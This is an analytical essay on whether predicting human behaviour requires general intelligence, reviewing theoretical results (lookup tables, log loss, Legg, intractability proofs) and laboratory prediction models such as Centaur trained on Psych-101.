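Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but a real predictor has to fit in a computer's memory. A terabyte holds about 8 × 10¹² bits. Even at one bit per entry, a complete table of that size could cover only questions of fewer than nine words. A thousand times as much memory would add only two words. So if a system with a terabyte of memory answers long, newly invented questions well, it cannot be looking them all up in a complete table.

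Ruling out a giant lookup table still does not tell us how a system works. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a relatively small table with tricks from ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If the user typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It fooled people surprisingly well in short conversations, but rarely for long when someone set out to test it.

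McDermott doubted that tricks could shrink the table enough while keeping it simple. In his example, a judge says his name is Pradeep and asks about it later. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program can store the name and use one branch for all of them. But he argued that replacing enough of the table in this way would mean solving the hard problems of AI, such as representing knowledge and following a topic. He put the burden of proof on anyone who claims otherwise. This is a reasonable judgement about programs that must handle any question, but he did not prove that every compact program would have to reason.

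Shieber did not prove it either. He assumed that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without exponential storage, and he claimed only to have answered Block's objection, not every possible objection. A trained predictor may also get a high average score by storing common cases and using rules of thumb for many of the rest. If it reproduces the mathematician's published proofs, it may have stored them, so predicting a proof she writes after its training ends would be better evidence that it can solve problems.

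## What mathematical results show about predicting people

How much a predictor's average score reveals about its ability to solve problems depends on how one calculates the score.

### Two predictors of a clerk

Suppose a clerk takes 1,000 actions in a month. Of these, 990 are habits, such as opening the post before reading email. In each of the other ten, he names the transaction that caused an error in the accounts, out of 1,000 that could at first sight be the cause. Predictor A can predict only his habits. Predictor B predicts them equally well and can also trace the errors. Both assign a probability of 0.9 to each habitual action he takes. For each error, B also assigns 0.9 to the transaction he names, while A assigns 0.001 to each of the 1,000 candidates.

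The simplest score is the share of actions a predictor guesses right. If each predictor guesses by drawing at random from its own probabilities, A is right about 89.1 per cent of the time on average (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.001) and B 90.0 per cent. B therefore gets about nine more guesses right over the month on average, but chance would typically shift that difference by about 13, so A could easily score higher.

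Another common score is *log loss*, the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is in bits. It is 0.152 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 9.97 bits for a probability of 0.001. A's mean log loss is then about 0.250 bits per action, and B's is 0.152. Ten actions account for about 40 per cent of A's total penalty.

Log loss also distinguishes A from B quickly, because they disagree about things the clerk does ten times a month. Each transaction the clerk names multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.9/0.001, or 900. In Yudkowsky's example, comparing two predictors took millions of samples because they disagreed only about a message the person never sends.

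Even so, a better mean log loss does not guarantee more ability. A and B give the clerk's habitual actions a probability of 0.9, but he always takes them, so both predictors are too cautious about his habits. If predictor C gave those actions 0.97 but knew no more about accounts than A does, its mean log loss would be about 0.143 bits, which is lower than B's. The scores also depend on how finely the possible outcomes are divided. If each error had only two possible causes, A would give each of them 0.5, and its mean log loss would be about 0.160 bits, only slightly higher than B's.

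A predictor therefore needs reasoning to score well only if the score gives enough weight to the clerk's hard problems. A manager who wants to know when the clerk will be at his desk can use A or C. Someone who wants the errors traced needs B, because a draw from B gives the clerk's answer nine times in ten, while a draw from A or C gives it once in a thousand. The simplest way to test for this ability is to score the ten hard problems separately.

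### Unpredictability and error

A predictor can also score badly because the person is hard to predict, and log loss lets one separate this from the predictor's own mistakes. Let p(x) be the probability that a person takes action x in some situation, and q(x) the probability the predictor gives to it. The expected log loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The first term on the right, the *entropy*, is the person's unpredictability. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the predictor's error, which is zero if q equals p everywhere and positive otherwise.

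Suppose the clerk has tea on 70 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, with no pattern. The entropy of his choice is about 0.88 bits, and no predictor can have a lower expected loss. A predictor that gives each drink a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 bit, so its error is 0.12 bits. One that gives tea a probability of 0.9 correctly treats tea as more likely, but it is so overconfident that its expected loss is higher, at about 1.10 bits.

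Entropy depends on what the description of the situation includes. If the clerk drinks coffee exactly when he has slept badly, a description that includes how he slept leaves no uncertainty about whether he will drink it. An accurate simulation based on a brain scan might leave very little. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach from a given description, and experimenters can estimate it by putting people in the same situation more than once. A score far from perfect may still be close to this ceiling, and then more intelligence would hardly improve it.

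A predictor can also lack relevant information without its probabilities being wrong. A predictor is *calibrated* if events it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. In the accounting-error example, A gives every candidate transaction a probability of 0.001. If the clerk names one in a thousand of those candidates, A is calibrated, although it has no information about accounts. An accountant who knows the answer can call A uninformative, but the answer does not show that A's probabilities are wrong, because they already reflect that lack of information.

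If "accurate" only means calibrated, an accurate predictor does not have to produce solutions to people's problems. If a mathematician solves one in twenty of the open problems she attempts, a forecaster who gives her a 5 per cent chance on each is calibrated. That forecast could help a funding body plan its budget, but nobody could get a proof from it. The supply claim therefore requires predictions that are informative as well as calibrated.

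Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, can be used to calculate how small the error must be for the supply claim. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence is E, measured with natural logarithms, the probability the predictor gives to any set of outcomes is off by at most √(E/2). To guarantee that the total probability of correct proofs is off by at most 0.05, as in the earlier example of the mathematician, E must be at most 0.005, or about 0.007 bits for the whole proof. For a 1,000-word proof, this allows an average error of about seven millionths of a bit per word, while English carries about five bits per word.

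This is a worst-case guarantee, so a predictor with a much larger error may still write good proofs. But its log loss would not show whether it does, because log loss gives only the sum of the mathematician's entropy and the predictor's error. Finding an error as small as the guarantee requires by subtraction would mean knowing her entropy equally precisely, which is difficult because she writes each proof only once. It is much easier to check the proofs the predictor writes.

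### Predictors for every sequence

Some mathematical results concern how complex a predictor must be to succeed on everything up to a given difficulty. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. He measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

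A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program needs only a few lines beyond the predictor's own code, so every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself.

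A predictor that outputs probabilities has the same problem, because the contrary program can output whichever digit the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then does no better than chance. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough, so the bound is close to exact.

The theorem is about predictors that can learn *all* sequences up to some complexity, so it doesn't imply that a predictor of people must be at least as complex as people are. A single complex sequence can be very easy to predict. Legg's example is a long random string followed by zeros forever. The random string can make the sequence as complex as one likes, but a predictor that always guesses 0 is right every time once the zeros begin. Similarly, the clerk's next action is usually obvious, even though a full account of his life might fill many volumes.

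The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that a single small predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates in fewer than 2ⁿ steps to the nth digit, once n is large. People have to act in real time, so if a computable sequence can represent their behaviour, it should fall well inside this class.

But the small predictor is too slow to use. After n digits, it runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which for 100 digits is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. The difficulty in predicting people therefore more likely lies in the computing time and data a predictor needs than in the length of its program.

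Program length is a poor measure of intelligence. A program can be long because it contains a large table of random digits, which makes it complex in Legg's sense but does not enable it to reason.

One part of the proof has a counterpart in human behaviour. If the clerk sees a prediction of what he will do next, he can do something else, which takes no special intelligence. So no predictor, however intelligent, can be reliable if he is shown its definite prediction before he acts. This problem matters for predictions that people will read and react to, but keeping the prediction from the clerk avoids it.

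Legg's definition of learning also sets no limit on how many mistakes a predictor can make before it learns a sequence, so one that took ten thousand years to learn the clerk's behaviour would qualify. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns. This is the version of the problem that matters for predicting people, but Legg warns that it is much harder to analyse.

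### Counting questions to a person

Another approach takes human ability as given and measures how much of it a problem requires. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) uses an idealised computer that can pass part of its work to a person. The person serves as an *oracle*, the computer science term for an outside source of answers whose inner workings the theory leaves out. The paper measures the person's and the computer's shares of the work separately.

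A program with only predictor A's abilities could do the clerk's job by asking a person about the ten accounting errors, or ten questions per 1,000 actions. A program with B's abilities would need to ask only about cases where its predictions were uncertain. One can therefore measure progress in AI by how much less human help programs need, and compare very different problems on the same scale. Shahaf and Amir also propose using the theory to find tests that automatically distinguish human users from computers.

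The model also allows AI-completeness to be defined by translation between problems, as NP-completeness is. Under Yampolskiy's later definition, which takes this approach, a problem is AI-complete if a human oracle can solve it and a computer can translate every other problem the oracle can solve into that problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

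Under such a definition, predicting the human oracle's answers is almost automatically AI-complete, because a program that solves a problem by questioning a person can question an accurate predictor of that person instead. This is the supply claim in formal terms, and it also requires the predictor to be accurate on whatever questions the program asks.

The definition provides no evidence for the requirement claim, because the theory assumes the oracle exists and doesn't cover how to build a substitute for it. Counting questions also leaves out how much work each one takes to answer. "Is there a dog in this picture?" and "Is this conjecture true?" each count as one question, but the second might take the mathematician two years.

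### Whether anyone can learn human behaviour from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning to behave like a person from examples is *intractable*, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. If the proof is correct, no practical amount of data and computing power will produce a general imitator of people.

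They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as they like. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person did in it. For every situation, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

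The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, provided it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like and situations are 100 digits long. Random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and with a margin of 1/n² the program would need to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time.

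Van Rooij and colleagues make the problem easier in other ways too. The data contain no errors, and a program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist. The engineer can use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and the method needs only a small but non-negligible chance of finding such a program. They argue that if this problem is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

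The program only has to produce a plausible behaviour, which an accurate predictor would easily do. So if the proof applied to human behaviour, it would also rule out learning an accurate predictor.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw strings of binary digits, each string labelled 0 or 1, and must determine whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these very different cases apart is intractable, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

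Now suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, test the program it produces on fresh strings, repeat this several times, and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if not, they would almost certainly be unpredictable. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists, and that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" whose resemblance to people fails under rigorous testing.

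In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof switches to a different learning problem partway through. The engineer needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the labelled strings in the proof can come from any source that a fast program can sample. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on those strings. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, and computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed functions are intractable to learn.

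Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks have classified well for more than a decade. It would even apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would work for almost anything in place of human behaviour.

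This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The clerk example is another reason to doubt that the theorem describes people. Predictor A is based only on his habits, yet a draw from it matches his action about 89 per cent of the time, far above chance. If the theorem covered him, nobody could learn an office worker's habits in a practical amount of time, even from perfect records. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that very simple situations may be learnable and expect the difficulty to appear as situations become more complex. But describing the clerk's office in more detail does not by itself make his habits harder to learn.

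Repairing the proof would be difficult because it would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that captures its structure, such as the fact that people's chess moves follow the rules. Guerzhoy reports that the paper and its first author both stress that the proof uses only sources a fast program can sample. He replies that this restriction still allows sources quite unlike people.

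One could instead look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can encrypt messages by hand, for example, and the output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key. But they usually work on paper, and the task may be much easier for a learner that sees their working. If the data include neither the working nor the key, prediction may be impossible, but Guerzhoy thinks such cases are not interesting. The same is true of the person who multiplies two large primes and writes down the product first. A predictor that fails on these cases could still do almost everything people do.

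A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. Convolutional neural networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of images, and another design might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy does not claim that such a design exists, and says that nobody has proved the learning problem tractable either.

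In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy repeats the objection and adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced people, and producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either something extremely unlikely happened here or the standard assumptions behind intractability proofs are wrong. This is a reasonable reply to the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but it has less force against the learning problem, because evolution did not work from a record of human behaviour. He also concedes that an extremely unlikely event is logically possible, since people could only find themselves on a planet where it had happened.

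Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a conclusion similar to that of van Rooij and colleagues, but with a different argument. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that people live in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past does not represent everything that may happen in the future.

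Landgrebe and Smith reject two replies that defenders of AI often make, that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function and that a computer can in principle simulate any finite physical process. They attribute much of AI systems' apparent progress on standard tests to flaws in the tests and to answers leaking into the training data. If they are right, an accurate simulation of a brain is also impossible. But their argument is about systems that can match human cognition in open-ended conditions, and it does not rule out a predictor that is useful within limits. One can forecast whether the mathematician will go to her office without a complete model of her. To rule out such a predictor for a particular use, a sceptic would have to show that the errors in any possible model are too large for that use.

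### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

Even a perfect record of what someone has done does not determine what they will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much uncertainty remains in an idealised case. The paper, from Google DeepMind, is about AI systems, but it starts from Dennett's idea of predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals.

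Bellot and colleagues study an agent that has an internal model of what causes what and chooses whatever this model predicts will lead to the best result. An observer trying to predict the agent knows how it rates results and has complete data on what follows from each decision in a familiar environment. The agent is *grounded*, meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of its decisions in that environment. They call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

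In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, X and Y. It has learned exactly how well each works for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. It must then treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients had this level naturally. Patients who had this level and recovered made up 40 per cent of all those given X and 20 per cent of all those given Y, so this part of the data favours X by 20 percentage points.

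The other 60 per cent of patients never had this blood pressure, so the data do not show how either treatment would work for them if they did. The AI might believe that X would cure all of them and Y none, or the reverse. It could therefore believe that the advantage of X over Y is anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

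In this simple case, with results scored from 0 to 1, the smallest advantage that decision d can have over decision d′ in the agent's view is

P(z) × E[result | d, z] − P(z) × E[result | d′, z] − (1 − P(z)),

where P(z) is how often the new condition z occurred naturally in the old data and E stands for the average result. If this is above zero, the observer can rule out d′. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had already had the required blood pressure and the data still favoured X by 0.2. The range would then be 0.1 to 0.3, and the AI would certainly choose X. The agent's behaviour in new conditions is thus more predictable when those conditions were common in the old environment.

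Bellot and colleagues also show that data from several environments can narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure will change, and the observer does not know how the agent will interpret this, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much data from the old environment is available.

Relaxing the assumptions makes the agent harder to predict. In the medical example, the smallest advantage X could have falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the agent's model may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure. If the agent instead has its own goal, which agrees with recovery in at least 90 per cent of the relevant cases, this lower bound falls to −0.64. When nothing connects its goal to recovery, the bound is −1 and the observer learns nothing from the data. An agent that does not always notice small differences is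 also harder to predict, because the observer can rule out a decision only if an alternative is better by a clear margin.

These relaxed cases are closer to people, who are often wrong about the effects of their actions and do not always choose what they think best. An observer also usually cannot see what someone is trying to achieve, which is a particular problem for systems that infer people's values from their choices. The positive results, in which the observer can rule out a decision, therefore apply to people only with wider margins for error. The negative results apply more directly. If complete data on an ideally rational agent leave two decisions possible, the same data on a person, who might not be rational, cannot rule out either one.

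The supply claim requires a predictor to stay accurate in situations that people invent for it. Records of someone's past behaviour cannot guarantee this by themselves, and a more intelligent predictor would not solve the problem, because it would still lack information about the person's beliefs. A predictor's failure in a new situation is therefore weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

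But someone predicting people usually has more evidence than the observer in these theorems. They can ask a doctor what she thinks the new drug will do, or look at how other doctors with the same training have treated patients who take it. This evidence rules out many beliefs that are consistent with her past decisions.

The ambiguity also matters less when the person can check the answer to a problem. If the mathematician turns to a subject she has never worked on, her earlier papers may be of little help in predicting which approach she will try. But any proof she finishes and is satisfied with will probably be correct, so a predictor that can distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones can narrow down what she will write.

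## Experiments that predict choices in psychology laboratories

In a laboratory, psychologists can put hundreds of people in the same situation, which lets them estimate the noise ceiling. They can also test very different predictors on the same choices, from a formula with two adjustable numbers to a large language model.

### How much a simple theory captures

In one experiment, 179 students in Zurich put a price on 50 lotteries. Each lottery had two possible outcomes, and the students named the sure amount that was worth the same to them as playing. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used the 8,906 answers to illustrate a measure they call *completeness*, the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a theory captures:

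completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average error on answers not used to fit the theory. For the lotteries, the error is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual price. The naive rule is that students value a lottery at its average payout. To estimate the best achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a 50-row lookup table that stores the mean answer to each lottery.

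The naive rule had an error of 103.81 and the table an error of 65.58. The table's error is still large because it holds one price per lottery, and different students priced the same lottery differently. Expected utility theory, which allows an extra pound to matter less to someone who already has many, had an error of 99.67. It closes 4.14 of the 38.23 gap between the naive rule and the table, so its completeness is 11 per cent. Cumulative prospect theory also allows people to give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. Its error was 67.38, which makes it 95 per cent complete. No predictor that knows only the prizes and their probabilities could do much better on these lotteries, even though prospect theory removes only about a third of the naive rule's error.

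A predictor that knew more about the students might be more accurate. If it had seen how a student priced other lotteries, it could allow for his caution, and the highest achievable accuracy would rise. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people in this way. They also warn that completeness depends on which situations the experimenter chose. For example, prospect theory might do worse on lotteries with more than two outcomes.

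A theory's completeness can depend heavily on the situations used to test it. One example is a test on first moves in simple games, where two players each pick one of three actions at the same time and a grid shows the payoffs for each combination. The theory tested assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they think about their opponent. In these games it always ended up predicting the action that pays best on average against an opponent who picks at random. This rule was 68 per cent complete for games in which no action was plainly inferior to another, and 97 per cent complete for games in which the predicted action had a much higher average payoff than the others.

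The theories did worst when people tried to behave randomly. Online workers made up strings of eight coin flips, and the theories had to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The best theory was only 24 per cent complete. More intelligence would not obviously have helped, because a table with 128 rows, one for each possible sequence of seven flips, scores 100 per cent by definition. The theories lacked knowledge of how people go wrong when they imitate a coin.

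A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raised this doubt about prospect theory's score of 95 per cent. In response, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that lowers a theory's score if many of its possible settings fit badly. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, instead test each method on made-up rules for pricing lotteries. These rules obey only basic restrictions, such as never pricing a lottery lower because a prize has gone up. They measure how badly the method fits the rules compared with predicting the average payout. A score near 0 means the method can fit almost any such rule.

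Prospect theory with three adjustable numbers scored 0.12 on this test. A version with two scored 0.58, so it rules out far more, but it predicted the real students almost equally well. In the same paper, a large language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a prediction program. Measured against a neural network designed for tables of data, the program was 98.9 per cent complete when the model could run and revise its code, and 98.8 per cent complete when it could not. The two-number version of prospect theory came close to both figures. The language model may even have had an advantage, since the experimental data are public and could have been in its training text.

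For this task, then, a broadly capable AI system predicts almost no better than a short formula. Economists and psychologists applied their general ability for decades to find the formula, but the formula itself lacks that ability and can only predict how a Zurich student would price a lottery.

### Thousands of choices between gambles

The theories above came from people's ideas about how others decide. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) searched for better ones automatically. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier data set, and trained neural networks on about nine-tenths of the pairs. They constrained some of the networks to follow the structure of an existing theory. In the simplest case, the network could learn any curve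 relating an amount of money to how much people value it, but had to combine values and probabilities exactly as expected utility theory does.

This network correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred in 81.4 per cent of the problems it had not seen. Letting it also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, raised the figure to 82.3 per cent. A network with no such restrictions reached 84.8 per cent. Much of this last gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered, which is not possible in the classic theories. Peterson and colleagues then built a model that mixes two value curves and two probability curves according to the pair of gambles, and it reached 84.2 per cent. Some of the remaining errors are probably on pairs where people split almost evenly, so that a small error in the estimated split changes which gamble the model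 predicts most people will prefer.

These networks had learned nothing except how people choose between gambles, and they turned out not to have learned even that in general. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the Peterson data, which came from online workers, with earlier experiments in university laboratories. A network trained on laboratory choices predicted the share of people who would pick a given gamble with a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems. On the online problems, its typical error was about 17 points. (These figures are square roots of the average squared errors in the paper.)

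The online workers' choices were closer to fifty-fifty, even when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some workers were guessing and others were choosing carelessly. When they added guessing and random noise to the network trained on laboratory data, its typical error online fell to about 12 points, close to the 11 points of a network trained on the online data. A more capable predictor would have made the same mistake without information about how carefully the participants were paying attention.

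### Centaur

Each of these predictors works in a single kind of experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one for any experiment a person could describe in words. They gathered the results of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. The collection, Psych-101, includes memory tests, choices between gambles, and "bandit" tasks, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

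They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They scored the model only on its predictions of participants' responses, so it learned to predict those and not the instructions. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small add-on, called an *adapter*, with 0.15 per cent as many parameters. This took about five days on one graphics processor. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

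Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on new participants in experiments it had been trained on. They measured its predictions by log loss, using natural logarithms. Centaur scored 0.44, the score a predictor would get by giving a probability of 0.64 to every choice people made. Cognitive models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments scored 0.56, equivalent to a probability of 0.57, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Llama without the extra training had only learned to continue text, but it scored 0.58, almost as good as the cognitive models.

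Centaur was also tested on new versions of familiar tasks. In the *two-step task*, a participant looks for treasure by choosing a spaceship that usually flies to one planet and sometimes to another. Some people repeat whatever worked last time, while others plan ahead slightly, using what they know about where each ship tends to go. When an experiment replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialised model 0.61, where lower is better. In a bandit task with three options, Centaur scored 0.42, although the most similar tasks in its training had only two. The specialised model scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among the three options.

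The most demanding new test used reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test, and Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning. Centaur scored 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92, so the training on other experiments helped. But questions on that test normally have five options, and giving each option equal probability would score 1.61. If this experiment also used five options, Centaur predicted the responses no better than that.

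Centaur can imitate participants if its own choices are fed back to it as if a participant had made them. In a two-armed bandit task, it earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar option in a similar way. In the two-step task, its simulated participants ranged from pure repeaters to pure planners, as real ones do. The supply claim holds here on a small scale, because the predictor can do what the participants did, but only in games about slot machines and spaceships.

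Critics have mostly questioned whether Centaur is a model of the mind. Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. They note that Binz and colleagues first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, then toned down the claim on publication. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) add in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can fit well on average and still fail on the few comparisons an experiment was designed to make. But they think a good fit to many related experiments, which Centaur has, is stronger evidence than a good fit to one.

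Neither objection counts against Centaur as a predictor. If a system can predict choices without thinking as people do, the requirement claim becomes less plausible, at least for choices of this kind. Centaur's score of 0.51 on the two-step task measures how well it predicts people, not how well it performs the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the task has no set of correct answers from which to calculate a human success rate.

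### Tests for statistical shortcuts

A participant who has pressed the left button nineteen times will probably press it again, and a predictor can use this without knowing what the buttons do. If Centaur relied mainly on patterns in past choices, its breadth would be less impressive than it looks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two earlier studies that found signs of this. Xie and Zhu reduced the text to a participant's past choices, while Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur kept most of its accuracy in both studies, but each covered only four experiments.

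Oh and Gobet ran a larger test on models of their own, which they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. They used 27 experiments and removed information in stages. For each stage, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over chance remained:

R = (ln k − loss with information removed) / (ln k − original loss)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the log loss from giving every option equal probability. R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it falls to chance.

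Without the instructions, R was 0.84, which agrees with Liu and Ding. The next stage kept the layout of every trial but replaced the details with vague phrases, such as "a shape" for a small white triangle or "some points" for the number of points won. R then fell to −0.12, slightly worse than chance. With only the past choices left, it was −0.26. Xie and Zhu's result held up on the two tasks with dependent trials that they had used, but it was not typical.

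These models clearly use what participants saw and were told. Past choices may still be a useful guide, because a predictor trained on them alone would have no reason to do worse than chance. The negative values suggest that the models become overconfident when the text no longer looks like their training data. Oh and Gobet did not run these tests on Centaur, so their results do not show how much it relies on past choices.

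In another test, they shuffled the order of a participant's earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, because order carries no information there. It changed them considerably in an experiment where each offer depends on the participant's previous answer. The models had learned which tasks have a meaningful order, though the test covered only one experiment of each kind. Oh and Gobet also note that nobody has tested whether such models behave sensibly in conditions with more extreme outcomes than any in Psych-101.

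### How small the model can be

Llama 3.1 70B can hold a conversation, write code and answer questions on most subjects. If predicting people across 160 experiments needed that breadth, much smaller language models should do worse. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101 and compared them with their reproduction of Centaur.

Model size made little difference when predicting new participants in familiar experiments. The reproduction scored 0.524 (lower is better) on the 38 comparison tasks. To match it, a model needed 8 billion parameters with the smallest adapter tested, 3 billion with an adapter the size of Centaur's, and 600 million with a larger one. The 600-million-parameter model has less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters. Training on behaviour improved its score from 0.731 to 0.528, about ten times the further 0.019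 gained by moving to 14 billion parameters.

The results were different for 18 experiments unlike those in the training data. The table shows log losses for the eight models that Oh and Gobet compare most closely, all from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The model in the last row was not trained on Psych-101.

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the eight trained models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
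| Gain from a tenfold larger model, Qwen3 | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Gain from a tenfold larger model, Llama 3 | 0.026 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, untrained on behaviour | 0.647 | 0.869 |

All fourteen trained models beat the untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. The largest model in each family was still clearly the best on the new experiments, and the gains from size showed no sign of levelling off. Similarly, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted behaviour well in six further kinds of experiment, while smaller models did so less consistently.

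A system far short of general intelligence can therefore predict choices in a wide range of laboratory tasks, provided it has data on other people's choices in those tasks. A model with 600 million parameters is more complex than a simple formula because it has learned from a great deal of text, but it is not an AGI. Greater capability helps when the task is new, as expected from the earlier argument about scope.

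The experiment does not show that breadth of capability is the only remedy. Oh and Gobet varied the number of participants in the training data and found that each doubling helped less than the last, but they always included all 160 experiments. A small model trained on two thousand kinds of experiment might also do well on a new kind.

Oh and Gobet suggest using their models to estimate noise ceilings. If several models of very different sizes all stop at about the same score, that score may be the best anyone can achieve in predicting those choices, and a psychological theory that scores lower has room to improve. They add that the training method could instead be limiting the scores, since it may miss some patterns in the data. A lookup table like the one for the lotteries does not have this weakness, but it needs many people to have faced exactly the same situation. In most bandit tasks,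 each participant has a different history after a few rounds.

Two other findings they cite suggest that a more generally capable system does not always predict people better. Binz and colleagues later found that the further training which turns a language model into a useful assistant makes its choices less like people's. Rmus and colleagues had a language model write psychological models as short programs, and the best of these matched or beat Centaur. As with the lottery formula, general ability helped to build the predictor, but the predictor itself was a small program for one task.

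### Tasks that take more thought

Laboratory experiments like these can test how well a system predicts the way people learn from rewards, take risks and remember. Few of them require long reasoning. The participant usually picks from a few options that the experimenter has listed, often within seconds, so the predictor doesn't have to come up with the answer itself. Each participant also appears in only one experiment, so nobody can check whether a model could predict the same person's behaviour across different kinds of task.

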